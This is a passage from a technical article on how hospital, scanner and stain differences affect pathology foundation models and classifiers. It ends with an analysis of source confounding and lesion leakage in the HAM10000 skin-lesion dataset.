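The example favours the foundation model by representing tissue and hospital as separate numbers. If a new hospital's staining also changed the tissue number, even a classifier trained on balanced data would make mistakes.

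### When the hospital and the diagnosis go together

The PathoROB paper reports a real case like the second row of the table. A classifier confidently called a clearly malignant patch normal because the patch came from a hospital the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

To measure the effect more generally, they trained linear probes on datasets that varied in how strongly hospital and diagnosis were linked. They measured the link with Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (each hospital supplies only one class). With two hospitals and two classes of equal size, a *V* of 0.5 means that 75% of the tumour patches come from one hospital and 75% of the normal patches from the other. The number of training patches and each hospital's share of them stay fixed, and the test set is always balanced, so any fall in accuracy must come from the link.

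Grisi and colleagues repeated this experiment with their 20 models. Models with a higher robustness index lost less accuracy as the link grew stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.86 on Camelyon. The correlation was weaker (0.65) at three Camelyon hospitals absent from the training data, probably because the probes were also being tested on unfamiliar slides. Developers can therefore use the index to get some indication of which models are prone to this shortcut before they train a classifier.

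They ran a similar test on 1,000 prostate biopsies from Radboud and the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, using four models that each produce one set of features for a whole slide. They measured the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, so if guessing gives 50%, a fall from 95% to 79.2% counts as a 35% loss. Averaged over all values of *V*, the loss was 6.5% for MOOZY, 7.8% for PRISM, 18.9% for TITAN and 24.5% for Prov-GigaPath.

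Carretero and colleagues tested whole-slide classification with six foundation models that produce features for patches. A second, trainable network combined these features into one prediction per slide. On all four datasets, accuracy generally fell as the link between hospital and diagnosis grew stronger. On Camelyon16, the predecessor of Camelyon17, balanced accuracy averaged over all values of *V* ranged from 54.7% to 79.1% depending on the foundation model and the second network, whereas guessing would give 50%.

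Those averages partly reflect how hard it is to find small metastases, so the link doesn't explain the whole shortfall. Robust features don't guarantee good results. KEEP was one of the two most robust models by both feature measures, but it averaged only 54.8% and 57.9% on Camelyon16 with the two networks. As the second network, a simple weighted average of patch features did better than a more complex transformer for five of the six models.

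### Is it harmful to encode the hospital?

Developers could reasonably object that a foundation model is meant to describe an image fully, including traces of staining and scanning. They would blame unbalanced training data instead. The Camelyon results partly support this objection. Virchow2's features reveal the hospital 96% of the time and tumour 99% of the time, so a model can encode both. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, also reports encouraging robustness from several foundation models, particularly after the researchers added a few slides with varied stains to the training data.

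Developers often can't balance their data. In The Cancer Genome Atlas, each tissue source site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so the code alone reveals the cancer type. Developers can also balance only the factors they know about. For example, a hospital might have replaced its scanner in the same year it began to receive more advanced cases, without anyone recording the link.

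De Jong and colleagues offer evidence that the hospital affects errors directly. They classified cancer types by a vote among nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours from the wrong class. For the two cancer types available from all five sources, if the source didn't matter, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same source as the patch being classified. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. But this test probably overstates the harm to an ordinary classifier, because a trained linear probe can learn to ignore some features, while a vote among neighbours uses them all as they are.

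In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) did train their classifiers, which makes their evidence harder to dismiss. The classifiers used features from eight foundation models to predict survival in colorectal cancer. Every training slide had gone through two scanners, so the scanner could not predict who would survive. The classifiers' scores for the same patient still varied with the scanner and the laboratory. When the researchers turned the scores into a good or poor prognosis, two slides from the same patient received the same prognosis 90% to 93% of the time for six of the foundation models, 86% for Phikon-v2 and 80% for Hibou-L.

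So with balanced data, a classifier gains nothing from using the scanner as a shortcut, but the scanner can still affect its predictions. This is probably because the features mix the scanner's effects with signs of disease, so a classifier that relies on those signs also responds to the scanner. Encoding the hospital seems harmless only if a classifier can separate it from the disease, which is only partly possible with the features of current models.

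### Correcting the features afterwards

The easiest fixes leave the foundation model unchanged. Kömen and colleagues tried normalising the stain and correcting the model's output features for differences between hospitals. According to BIFOLD, such corrections substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by the hospital but did not eliminate it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that accuracy still fell when researchers combined the two methods.

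ComBat, a method from genetics, is commonly used to correct features. It estimates how much each hospital shifts and stretches every feature, then reverses the change. Carretero and colleagues applied it to 48 combinations of foundation model, second network and dataset. Average accuracy over all values of *V* fell in 34 combinations and rose in 14. The method helped in 9 of 12 combinations on Camelyon16 but hurt in 11 of 12 on a breast cancer dataset.

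A correction like this is least reliable when hospital and diagnosis are closely linked, which is also when developers need it most. If nearly all the tumour slides come from one hospital, subtracting the hospital's effect can also remove part of the disease's effect, much as CORAL's penalty can. ComBat is designed to preserve biological differences, but it cannot separate them from hospital effects when hospital and diagnosis match exactly.

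### Training the classifier to be consistent

Henriksen and colleagues also left the foundation models unchanged and modified only the classifier's training. They used pairs of scans of the same slide from two scanners and added two penalties to the usual loss. The first is a contrastive penalty, which pulls together the features of the same piece of tissue in both scans and pushes apart those of different patients. The second is the squared difference between the classifier's final scores for the two scans. It matters because later layers of the classifier could amplify a small remaining difference in the features. Once trained, the classifier needs only one scan per slide.

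The study was unusually large, with 27,042 whole-slide images from 6,155 patients. The main test used patients from a separate clinical trial and included some scanners absent from training. Henriksen and colleagues measured inconsistency as the standard deviation of a patient's scores across slides, relative to the overall spread. For six of the foundation models, inconsistency was around 0.25 with ordinary training and below 0.1 with the penalties. Agreement on the prognosis rose above 95% for the same six. Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 also improved but remained less consistent.

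Accuracy at predicting survival stayed the same or improved. Accuracy also improved for all eight models on a second task, predicting whether early colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. With Virchow2's features, the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between slides rose from 83% to 97%. These gains are further evidence that encoding the scanner is harmful, although the penalties may also have helped by limiting overfitting.

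As developers increase the weight on the penalties, accuracy first rises and then falls, while consistency keeps improving. A classifier that gave every patient the same score would be perfectly consistent, even though it could not tell patients apart. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and the task, so developers need separate data to choose it. They also need slides scanned on at least two machines, which takes time and money.

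### Retraining the foundation model

Fixing a foundation model could help every classifier that uses it. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten models and raised their average robustness index over three PathoROB datasets from 0.72 to 0.87. All ten improved. On Camelyon alone, Phikon-v2 went from 0.019 to 0.702 and UNI2-h from 0.544 to 0.901, but the original Phikon reached only 0.244 after fine-tuning.

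Filiot and colleagues also sorted Phikon-v2's features for Camelyon patches into clusters automatically. Before retraining, the clusters partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to tumour. Radboud, Canisius-Wilhelmina and Rijnstate, which use the same make of scanner, formed one group, while Utrecht and LabPON each formed their own. After retraining, the clusters matched tumour and normal tissue fairly well and had almost no relation to the hospital. The retraining used no slides from these five hospitals.

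The work comes from the company Waiv, which has released two of the retrained models but not the training method. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) criticises this and describes an open alternative. The alternative uses a public set of tissue samples stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners, which gives 91 versions of corresponding tissue. Training changes only small added components, less than 5% of the model's size, and leaves the original weights fixed.

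At each training step, the program picks two versions, for example a pale stain on one scanner and a dark stain on another, and 900 locations in the tissue. For each patch in one version, the model has to find the matching location among all 900 patches in the other. If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between patch *i* in the first version and patch *j* in the second, the basic loss for patch *i* is

−log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ).

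The constant τ, set to 0.07, controls how heavily the loss penalises wrong candidates that score close to the right one. All 900 candidates have the same stain and scanner, so the model can't use colour to find the right one and has to match the tissue.

The table compares the average index after each kind of retraining for five models that both studies included.

| Model | Original | Filiot and colleagues | Open contrastive method |
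|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.811 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.909 |

The two methods gave similar results, and four of the five models ended up close to 0.91 despite different starting points. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) also trained a small added component with strong image alterations and found fewer traces of the source dataset in the features.

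### What the repairs cost

Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance, and their averages on three other benchmarks improved. Results for individual models are less uniform, most clearly for calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Averaged over all ten models, this gap hardly changed, but it grew for five of them and shrank for the other five. It rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percentage points for Virchow2 and fell from 3.7 to 2.5 for UNI2-h.

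The open contrastive method worsened calibration for four of seven models. For Midnight-12k, Virchow2 and UNI2-h, the change was larger than the variation between training runs. The other method had improved calibration for Midnight-12k and UNI2-h, so robustness doesn't seem to require worse calibration. A hospital that switches to a retrained model should still expect to recheck the model's probabilities and operating threshold.

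The open method also lowered scores on cancer images from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Scores fell in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test, by an average of 5 points. Cancer type and image source are correlated in that archive, so the original models may have earned part of their scores by recognising the source, a shortcut that the retraining removed. The retraining may equally have removed useful information about the tissue. A test on the same cancer types from hospitals outside the archive could help settle this, but the study did not include one.

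Developers have begun to treat PathoROB as a target. The open method uses the robustness index to decide when to stop training, so the reported gains in the index are somewhat too optimistic. Tests not used to make that choice give better evidence. On 38 such slide-classification tasks from another public cancer collection, the average AUC rose for all seven models, by 0.009 to 0.038. Aignostics also reports PathoROB scores for its own newer model, *Atlas 2* (2026), trained on 5.5 million slides from three institutions. As more developers tune their models to the same patches, a high index will become weaker evidence of how those models behave on slides from other hospitals.

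## What happens when only the scanner or the stain changes?

When only the scanner changes, pathology models usually still rank patients in much the same order, but their predicted probabilities can shift. A hospital that keeps its old operating threshold may then miss more disease or raise more false alarms. The effect of changing only the stain is harder to measure, because a laboratory can scan a slide many times but normally stains it once.

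A comparison between hospitals can't isolate the effect of the scanner or the stain, because the patients differ too. Researchers separate these effects with a paired design, in which they scan one slide on several machines or have several laboratories stain neighbouring sections of one tumour. The patient and the disease stay the same, so a change in the model's output must come almost entirely from the scanner or the stain.

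### The same slide on five scanners

In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 H&E slides on five scanners from four manufacturers. They aligned the five scans of each slide and cut the same ten regions, each 0.8 mm wide, from every scan. The public dataset has 480 tissue samples and 2,400 patches.

Pairing scans of the same tissue makes differences between scanners easier to see. When Ryu and colleagues plotted the colours of all the patches together, the five scanners overlapped heavily because the tissue itself varied so much. They then plotted only how each patch differed from a reference scan of the same region, made on a Leica scanner. The scanners separated clearly in this plot, except for a second Leica model whose colours were close to the reference.

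Ryu and colleagues also tested a network that outlines cancer and the connective tissue around it. If *A* and *B* are the areas that the network marks on two scans of one region, their agreement is the Dice score,

Dice = 2|*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|).

Two outlines of 100 pixels each that share 85 pixels score 0.85, or 85%. Five scanners make ten pairs, and the table gives the average agreement across those pairs and the agreement for the worst one. The last column compares the network's outlines with human ones on a separate set of slides.

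| Training | Average pair | Worst pair | Agreement with human outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 84.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Random colour changes | 86.8% | 78.7% | 80.5% |
| Random colour changes and consistency penalty | 89.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |

The consistency penalty compares the network's outlines for a training image with those for a recoloured copy, so it needs no paired scans. It improved agreement most for the pair of scanners with the lowest agreement. But weights above 0.3 made the outlines less accurate, the same trade-off that Henriksen and colleagues found. The SCORPION patches have no human outlines, so when the network's outlines for two scans of a patch differ, the dataset can't show which is correct.

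### A mutation prediction that varies with the scanner

Some models predict things that a pathologist can't see directly, such as mutations in the *EGFR* gene, which affect the choice of drugs for lung cancer. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) trained *EGFR* classifiers on public slides, using features from five foundation models. They tested the classifiers on 224 specimens with known mutation status, each scanned on six machines.

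The AUC ranged from 0.733 to 0.821. To measure the scanner's effect, Carloni and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each specimen's six log-odds scores by the absolute value of their mean. Averaged over specimens, this coefficient of variation was between 0.324 and 0.450, depending on the foundation model. It was only 0.116 to 0.174 for one scanner at two magnifications, though that compares two scans instead of six.

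The coefficient divides the standard deviation by the mean, so it can become very large when the mean is close to zero. Suppose three scanners give one patient log-odds of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2, and another patient −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The standard deviation is 0.2 for both, but the coefficient is 0.1 for the first patient and 2.0 for the second. The variation matters more in practice for the second patient, because log-odds of zero mean a probability of 50% and the prediction changes with the scanner. But a few such patients can dominate the average, so a coefficient of 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of predictions change.

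Carloni and colleagues then added a contrastive penalty similar to the one Henriksen and colleagues used. It reduced the coefficient by between 8% and 69% in all five models, and each model's AUC rose slightly. Training needed paired scans of only 54 specimens. Adding more kinds of scanner helped until there were five, and the least useful combinations often contained two similar Leica models. A laboratory that can borrow only a few scanners should therefore choose different makes.

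A map of a model's features can make the model look more robust to scanner changes than it is, so testing its predictions is safer. For UNI, a two-dimensional map showed no obvious grouping by scanner, yet the coefficient of variation was 0.401, close to the middle of the range.

### Stable rankings, shifting probabilities

The clearest evidence on thresholds comes from Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*. They scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners. Two of the scanners were the same Hamamatsu model and served as a control, because their scans should give nearly the same results.

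They compared 13 pathology models and a network pretrained on everyday photographs. For each one, they trained classifiers on breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas to predict the tumour's grade and whether it carried each of three proteins that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2. They trained every classifier ten times on different subsets of the data and applied it to all five scans of the Stockholm slides.

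The AUC was broadly similar across scanners, although most models graded tumours somewhat less well on a small Grundium scanner limited to 20× magnification. The predicted probabilities were much less stable. Thiringer and colleagues plotted each patient's probability on one scanner against the probability on another, so the points would lie along the diagonal if the scanner made no difference. For most pairs of scanners, the points curved systematically away from the diagonal, but the probabilities from the two Hamamatsu scanners matched almost perfectly.

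Suppose that a new scanner lowers every patient's log-odds by 0.8. A patient whose probability was 65% on the old scanner had log-odds of ln(0.65/0.35) = 0.62. On the new scanner, the log-odds are −0.18 and the probability is 45%. With a threshold of 50%, every patient who scored between 50% and 69% on the old scanner now tests negative. As with the uniformly paler stain in the earlier example, the AUC stays the same but sensitivity can fall.

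Thiringer and colleagues also measured how often the final answer changed between scanners, using Fleiss' kappa with the five scanners treated as five raters. Kappa ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 predicting HER2, to 0.85, for CONCH v1.5 predicting the oestrogen receptor. If a model called half the patients positive, it would give the same answer on two scanners for 70% of patients at a kappa of 0.4, and for 92.5% at a kappa of 0.85.

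No model was both the most accurate and the most consistent. CONCH, CONCH v1.5 and H0-mini had some of the most stable features, but UNI and the H-optimus models tended to have a higher AUC. Larger and newer models weren't always more stable. CTransPath, a small model from 2022, was more consistent than several much larger successors.

Virchow2 did badly on one of the feature tests, although it has one of the highest robustness indices on PathoROB. The two tests measure different things. A model scores well on PathoROB if tumour patches from different hospitals lie close together. Thiringer and colleagues used a much stricter test, checking whether each patient's slide kept the same nearest neighbours on all five scanners. A model could separate tumour from normal tissue on every scanner even if the order of similarity among 384 tumours changed completely.

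The study covers one type of cancer at one hospital. Thiringer and colleagues also infer the change in sensitivity from the shift in probabilities. They don't report how many patients a model would miss on each scanner's images at a fixed threshold.

### Correcting the threshold on a new scanner

Changing the scanner can make a model much worse at finding dividing cells. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (2021), detectors had an average F1 of 0.683 on images from the scanner used for training and 0.359 on images from another. The size of the shift in a detector's features was almost uncorrelated with its performance (0.039).

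*Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification* (Gao, Kwon and Ramirez, 2026) investigated how much of such a loss comes from the threshold. Foundation models are too slow to check every candidate cell on a slide, so developers train small networks to imitate them. Gao et al. used 4,435 cells from 150 breast cancers, 50 cancers from each of three scanners. They trained the small networks and chose a threshold on cells from two scanners, then used the networks to classify cells from the third.

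Training a small ResNet-18 to imitate a foundation model raised its AUC on the new scanner from 0.872 to between 0.879 and 0.894. The network ranked cells better, but F1 hardly changed because the network's scores had shifted relative to the threshold.

The correction adds one number, *b*, to the small network's log-odds for every cell. Both the small network and the foundation model classify some unlabelled cells from the new scanner, and the program chooses *b* so that the small network's average probability equals the foundation model's. The table shows F1 on the new scanner for two small networks trained to imitate H-optimus-0, which reached 0.814.

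| Small network | Old threshold | After adding *b* | Threshold chosen with new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.765 | 0.801 | 0.800 |

The correction worked as well as choosing a new threshold from expert labels, and five unlabelled images were almost enough for this. But it needed a foundation model with a good threshold of its own. F1 barely improved when UNI was the model to imitate.

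A simpler correction keeps the share of positive cells the same as on the old scanners. This worked nearly as well for the ResNet-18, but only because dividing cells were about equally common on all three scanners. When Gao, Kwon and Ramirez resampled the cells so that 20% or 60% were dividing, the simpler correction gave an F1 0.061 to 0.083 lower than the foundation model's guidance did.

Methods that estimate the new prevalence from the scores failed even without resampling. On one scanner, 35% of the cells were dividing, but the ResNet-18 classified only 21% as positive. The methods estimated that just 4% to 9% were dividing, because they counted the scanner's effect on the scores as a change in prevalence. F1 fell to between 0.52 and 0.55.

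These results come from one dataset with different patients on each scanner, so differences in the cells themselves may explain some of the loss. For the threshold problem, Gao, Kwon and Ramirez cite another 2026 study, by Wen and colleagues, that used the same slides rescanned on different scanners. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold changed from one scanner to the next.

Another option is to correct the features before they reach the classifier. Filiot and colleagues plotted H-optimus-0's features for tissue stained with a single protocol. Each scanner's points formed a cloud of similar shape but in a different place, which suggests that changing the scanner mostly adds a constant to the features. If so, subtracting that constant should remove much of the scanner's effect.

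Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimate the shift from a single slide, without knowing which scanner produced it. To correct one region of a SCORPION slide, the method matches the other nine regions to similar tissue in a bank of images from a reference scanner. The typical difference between the regions and their matches gives a first estimate of the shift, and a formula learned from paired scans then refines it. Subtracting the refined estimate brought the features 16.3% to 38.5% closer to those from the reference scanner.

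Most of the benefit came from knowing how scanners differ in general. Regions from an unrelated slide on the same scanner worked almost as well as regions from the same slide, which accounted for only 6.3% to 8.9% of the improvement. For a familiar scanner, subtracting its average shift worked about as well as the full method. Hou and Huang did not test whether diagnoses improved.

Colours can also be corrected at the scanner. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* evaluates a method that scans a slide whose true colours have been measured with a laboratory instrument, then adjusts the scanner's output to match them. One calibration could serve every model a hospital uses, but it would not correct differences in staining.

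### The same tumour in 30 laboratories

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, is the largest controlled experiment on staining. The Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital near London chose one tumour for each of 14 diagnoses and cut 30 neighbouring sections from each. Thirty other British hospital laboratories each stained one section of every tumour by their usual method. The orthopaedic hospital then scanned the slides on three machines, producing 1,243 whole-slide images.

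No two sections show exactly the same cells. Each section was 4 micrometres thick, so the first and last were about 0.12 mm apart, which is several cells deep. The diagnosis should still be the same throughout.

When the researchers separated the dyes and plotted their colours, the images grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. Within each diagnosis, UNI2-h's features also formed three groups, one for each scanner, but did not group by laboratory. TITAN's whole-slide features hardly separated by scanner or laboratory. Both models' features grouped strongly by diagnosis, but each diagnosis was represented by only one tumour, so this grouping may partly reflect differences between the individual tumours.

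The often-quoted accuracy figures come from a different, unpaired part of the study. The researchers trained classifiers on slides from the orthopaedic hospital and tested them on 813 slides from other patients, stained at 74 institutions and scanned on the same make of scanner. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses for five of the seven models.

| Model | Slides from the training laboratory | Slides from 74 institutions |
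|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Virchow | 92.1% | 85.9% |
| UNI2-h | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| CONCH v1.5 | 91.1% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The best models lost 6 to 10 points. Staining probably explains part of the drop, but the patients differed too. Much of the drop came from two diagnoses, nodular fasciitis and intramuscular myxoma.

Adding 121 externally stained slides to the 835 in the training set recovered much of the lost accuracy for UNI2-h, CONCH v1.5 and two other models. For TITAN, Virchow and PRISM, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Three models became slightly less accurate on the original laboratory's slides. A few external slides therefore seem most useful for models that transfer badly without them.

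### Simulating measured stains

Restaining tissue in many laboratories is slow, so Schoenpflug and colleagues simulate the differences from measurements. They first select real staining conditions from a public library of tissue prepared with 11 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. They then use the Macenko method to measure the colour and amount of each dye on every test slide. Finally, they recolour the slides to match the selected conditions and run the model on each version.

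The test used four conditions: weak staining, strong staining, dyes similar in colour, and dyes clearly different in colour. It covered 306 models that predict microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair that can affect treatment, in 738 patients with colorectal cancer. Each patient's tissue stayed exactly the same across conditions, whereas even neighbouring sections of tissue differ.

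For each model, Schoenpflug and colleagues subtracted its lowest AUC from its highest. The difference ranged from 0.007 to 0.079, so staining barely affected some models and clearly affected others. Models with a higher AUC on the original slides tended to vary slightly less (correlation −0.28), but the relationship is too weak for a hospital to assume that an accurate model is also stable.

The simulation changes colour but not sharpness, section thickness or tissue damage, so real differences between laboratories could have larger effects. Judging stability by AUC also misses shifts in probability like those Thiringer and colleagues found.

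### Does the scanner or the stain matter more?

Studies disagree about whether the scanner or the stain matters more, partly because they measure different things. The soft-tissue study reports that scanner variation is a dominant source of lost performance. Schoenpflug and colleagues measured the colours in their library. They found that the angle between the two dyes' colours varied more between staining protocols (a standard deviation of 3.7°) than between scanners (1.9°), but the strength of each dye varied slightly more between scanners.

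*Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts* (Akebli and Della Mea, 2026) compares how well ten foundation models perform on new scanners and at new medical centres, which differ in staining and patients among other things. On the easier of two tasks, telling colorectal tumours from benign tissue, every model had an AUC close to 1 even on unfamiliar sources. The harder task was to sort patches of breast tissue into four classes, using 583 slides from five centres and seven scanners.

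| Breast tissue, ten models | New centre | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 3.6 to 8.8 points | 5.6 to 10.9 points |
| Loss of F1 | 6.9 to 14.0 points | 13.6 to 19.5 points |
| Loss of AUC | 1.6 to 3.8 points | 1.7 to 3.7 points |

The AUC again reflects little of the drop in performance. The most worrying error was calling non-invasive tissue invasive, which could lead to the wrong treatment. With Virchow2, this happened to 2.8% of non-invasive patches from familiar sources, 8.2% from new centres and 14.1% from new scanners. With Phikon-v2, the figures were 3.9%, 24.4% and 30.4%.

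The F1 figures may exaggerate how much worse the models do on new scanners than at new centres. The data from one of the seven scanners included no invasive tissue, and the F1 for a class with no true cases is 0 if the model predicts it even once. Unless Akebli and Della Mea left the class out for that scanner, this alone could lower the average F1 for invasive tissue by about 13 points and the overall F1 by about 3. The actual extra loss for invasive tissue on new scanners was similar, at 10 to 14 points for all ten models. Accuracy doesn't have this problem, and its extra loss was only about 2 points.

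The breast slides were also unpaired, so patients and laboratories differed between scanners too. The soft-tissue study used pairs to examine colour, but its claim about performance has less support, because accuracy fell most on slides from other laboratories that were scanned on the same make of scanner as the training slides. In a separate test, the researchers trained classifiers on the same slides scanned by three different machines, then tested them all on images from one of the three. TITAN and UNI2-h did about equally well whichever scanner supplied the training images, while CONCH v1.5, Virchow and PRISM did worse when the training and test images came from different scanners.

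The choice of stains and scanners also affects the answer. The 30 British laboratories used their routine methods, which may be fairly alike, while the library that Schoenpflug and colleagues used includes protocols designed to produce different colours. Adding an unusual scanner or an extreme stain to either study could reverse its result. A fair comparison would need tumours from many patients, each stained in several laboratories and scanned on several machines, with accuracy measured for every combination. The images released with the soft-tissue study come close to this design, but they show only 14 tumours, too few to estimate how often a model would misdiagnose new patients.

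## Can HAM10000 measure domain shift?

HAM10000 can measure domain shift only if researchers keep one of its sources out of training or test their model on another collection. If they split the images at random, every source supplies both training and test images, so the test measures in-distribution performance. The score may also be too high, because an image's source helps predict the diagnosis and many lesions appear in more than one photograph.

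### Two clinics and four sets of images

Tschandl and colleagues assembled the dataset from photographs taken over 20 years. Cliff Rosendahl, one of the three authors, took all the Queensland images at his own practice between 2008 and 2017, using two models of DermLite dermatoscope. He gave each lesion a number that linked it to a pathology report. A program extracted 36,802 images linked to reports. Tschandl and colleagues kept 2,259 after removing ordinary close-ups, overviews of the body, lesions without pigment and diagnoses outside the chosen classes.

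Vienna contributed three sets. The oldest is film slides, which the department took with a Heine dermatoscope before it had digital cameras. The second is photographs taken since 2005, mainly with a DermLite FOTO, and sometimes shows a lesion three times at different magnifications. The third comes from MoleMax HD, a system the department has used since 2015 to monitor high-risk patients.

Tschandl and colleagues cropped the film slides and MoleMax images by hand, and corrected the colours of any image in the dataset that was too dark or looked yellow or green. This probably made the four sets look more alike. Few clinics would have a dermatologist correct each photograph before giving it to a model, so images from a new clinic may differ from HAM10000 more than the four sets differ from each other.

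Three of the dataset's seven diagnostic classes are malignant or precancerous: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and akiec, which combines actinic keratoses with Bowen's disease, an early cancer confined to the outer layer of the skin. The table gives the number of images from each source.

| | Queensland | Vienna, film | Vienna, since 2005 | Vienna, MoleMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 342 | 67 | 680 | 24 |
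| Basal cell carcinoma | 296 | 5 | 211 | 2 |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease (akiec) | 295 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Mole (melanocytic nevus) | 803 | 350 | 1,832 | 3,720 |
| Benign keratosis | 490 | 10 | 475 | 124 |
| Dermatofibroma | 30 | 4 | 51 | 30 |
| Vascular lesion | 3 | 3 | 82 | 54 |
| **All images** | 2,259 | 439 | 3,363 | 3,954 |
| Malignant or precancerous | 41.3% | 16.4% | 27.4% | 0.7% |
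| Diagnosis from pathology | 100% | 100% | 77.1% | 1.2% |

### Where the diagnoses come from

Tschandl and colleagues accepted four kinds of evidence for a diagnosis. For 53.3% of the images, pathologists had examined tissue from the lesion. A mole under observation counted as benign if Harald Kittler, a coauthor, saw no change over three follow-up visits or 18 months. Some benign keratoses on the face were diagnosed by confocal microscopy, which shows living skin in almost cellular detail. The remaining labels are expert opinion on typical benign lesions, accepted only if Tschandl and Kittler independently gave the same clear diagnosis.

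Under these rules, only benign lesions could enter the dataset without a pathology report, so all 1,954 malignant or precancerous images should have one. The percentages imply that about 42% of the benign images do too.

The benign lesions probably also differ in how hard they are to classify. Doctors had taken tissue from every benign lesion in the Queensland set, presumably often because it looked suspicious. The MoleMax set consists mostly of moles that doctors had monitored without removing. These moles should be easier to distinguish from melanoma, whichever camera took the picture.

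### What a model could learn from the source

Malignant and precancerous lesions make up 41.3% of the Queensland images and 0.7% of the MoleMax images. Queensland supplied 295 of the 327 akiec images, and MoleMax supplied more than half of the mole images. MoleMax images make up nearly 40% of the dataset, and a model that recognised them and called every one a mole would be right 94.1% of the time without using any features of the lesions.

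A network might identify an image's source from clues such as the camera's colours, the type of light and the sun damage typical of Queensland patients. *FLamby* (2022), a benchmark for training models across hospitals without pooling their data, offers some evidence of this. It includes HAM10000's four sets and collections from Barcelona and New York. On a map of image features from a network pretrained on everyday photographs, some of the six sources formed separate clusters, while others overlapped.

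Some clues to an image's source are also evidence about the disease. Sun exposure causes most actinic keratoses, so damaged skin around a lesion is a reasonable sign of higher risk. Age is a similar clue. *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization* (2025) points out that melanoma occurs mostly in older patients and that skin changes with age. A model that uses these clues may still do worse at a clinic where nearly all patients are old or have sun-damaged skin. The make of camera is purely a shortcut because it has no such connection to the disease.

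To see how much the source alone could help, suppose that a model scores each image by the share of malignant and precancerous lesions in its set. Queensland images score highest and MoleMax images lowest. If we pair every malignant or precancerous image with every benign one, the two images come from different sets in 77% of pairs, and the model ranks 87% of those correctly. In the other 23%, both images have the same score, which counts as half right. The AUC is therefore

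0.77 × 0.87 + 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.78.

A random split puts the same mix of sources in the training and test images, so this model would do about equally well on both. But on images from any one source, its AUC would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

This calculation shows how much a model could gain from using the source, but trained networks may rely on it less. Reporting the AUC separately for each source would help show how much they rely on it, as it did for the two hospitals in the chest X-ray study.

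### The same lesion in training and test images

HAM10000's 10,015 images show 7,470 distinct lesions, according to *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024). Of these lesions, 1,956 appear in two to six photographs each, and these photographs make up 45% of the dataset. Tschandl and colleagues included the extra photographs because photographs of a lesion from several angles and distances can help a model learn.

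Multiple photographs of the same lesion cause leakage when researchers split the dataset by image. Suppose that a random 80% of the images go into the training set. If a test image's lesion has one other photograph, there is an 80% chance that the model has trained on it. If there are two others, the chance that it has trained on at least one is 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Over the whole dataset, about 39% of test images would show a lesion that the model had trained on, labeled with its diagnosis. The model could classify these images correctly by memorizing the lesion.

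*Less Is More* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found 765 lesions in more than one part of an existing split of HAM10000. The best-documented case is DermaMNIST, a version of the dataset with images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels for quick experiments. Abhishek and colleagues obtained the file names behind its official split and found 1,006 lesions in more than one part. To correct this, they had to move 778 of the 2,005 test images into the training set.

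Abhishek and colleagues also searched HAM10000 for near-identical images with different lesion numbers. They found 18 pairs in which both images show the same lesion, so even a split by lesion number can put a few lesions in both the training and test sets.

Accuracy rose on the corrected DermaMNIST, though one might expect it to fall. A ResNet-18 scored 73.5% on the original and 82.5% on the corrected version, both at 28 by 28 pixels. Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because the corrected version has more training images and a smaller, different test set. The remaining test images may also be easier, because removing lesions with several photographs probably left a larger share of MoleMax moles. Tschandl and colleagues had kept only the latest MoleMax image of each monitored mole.

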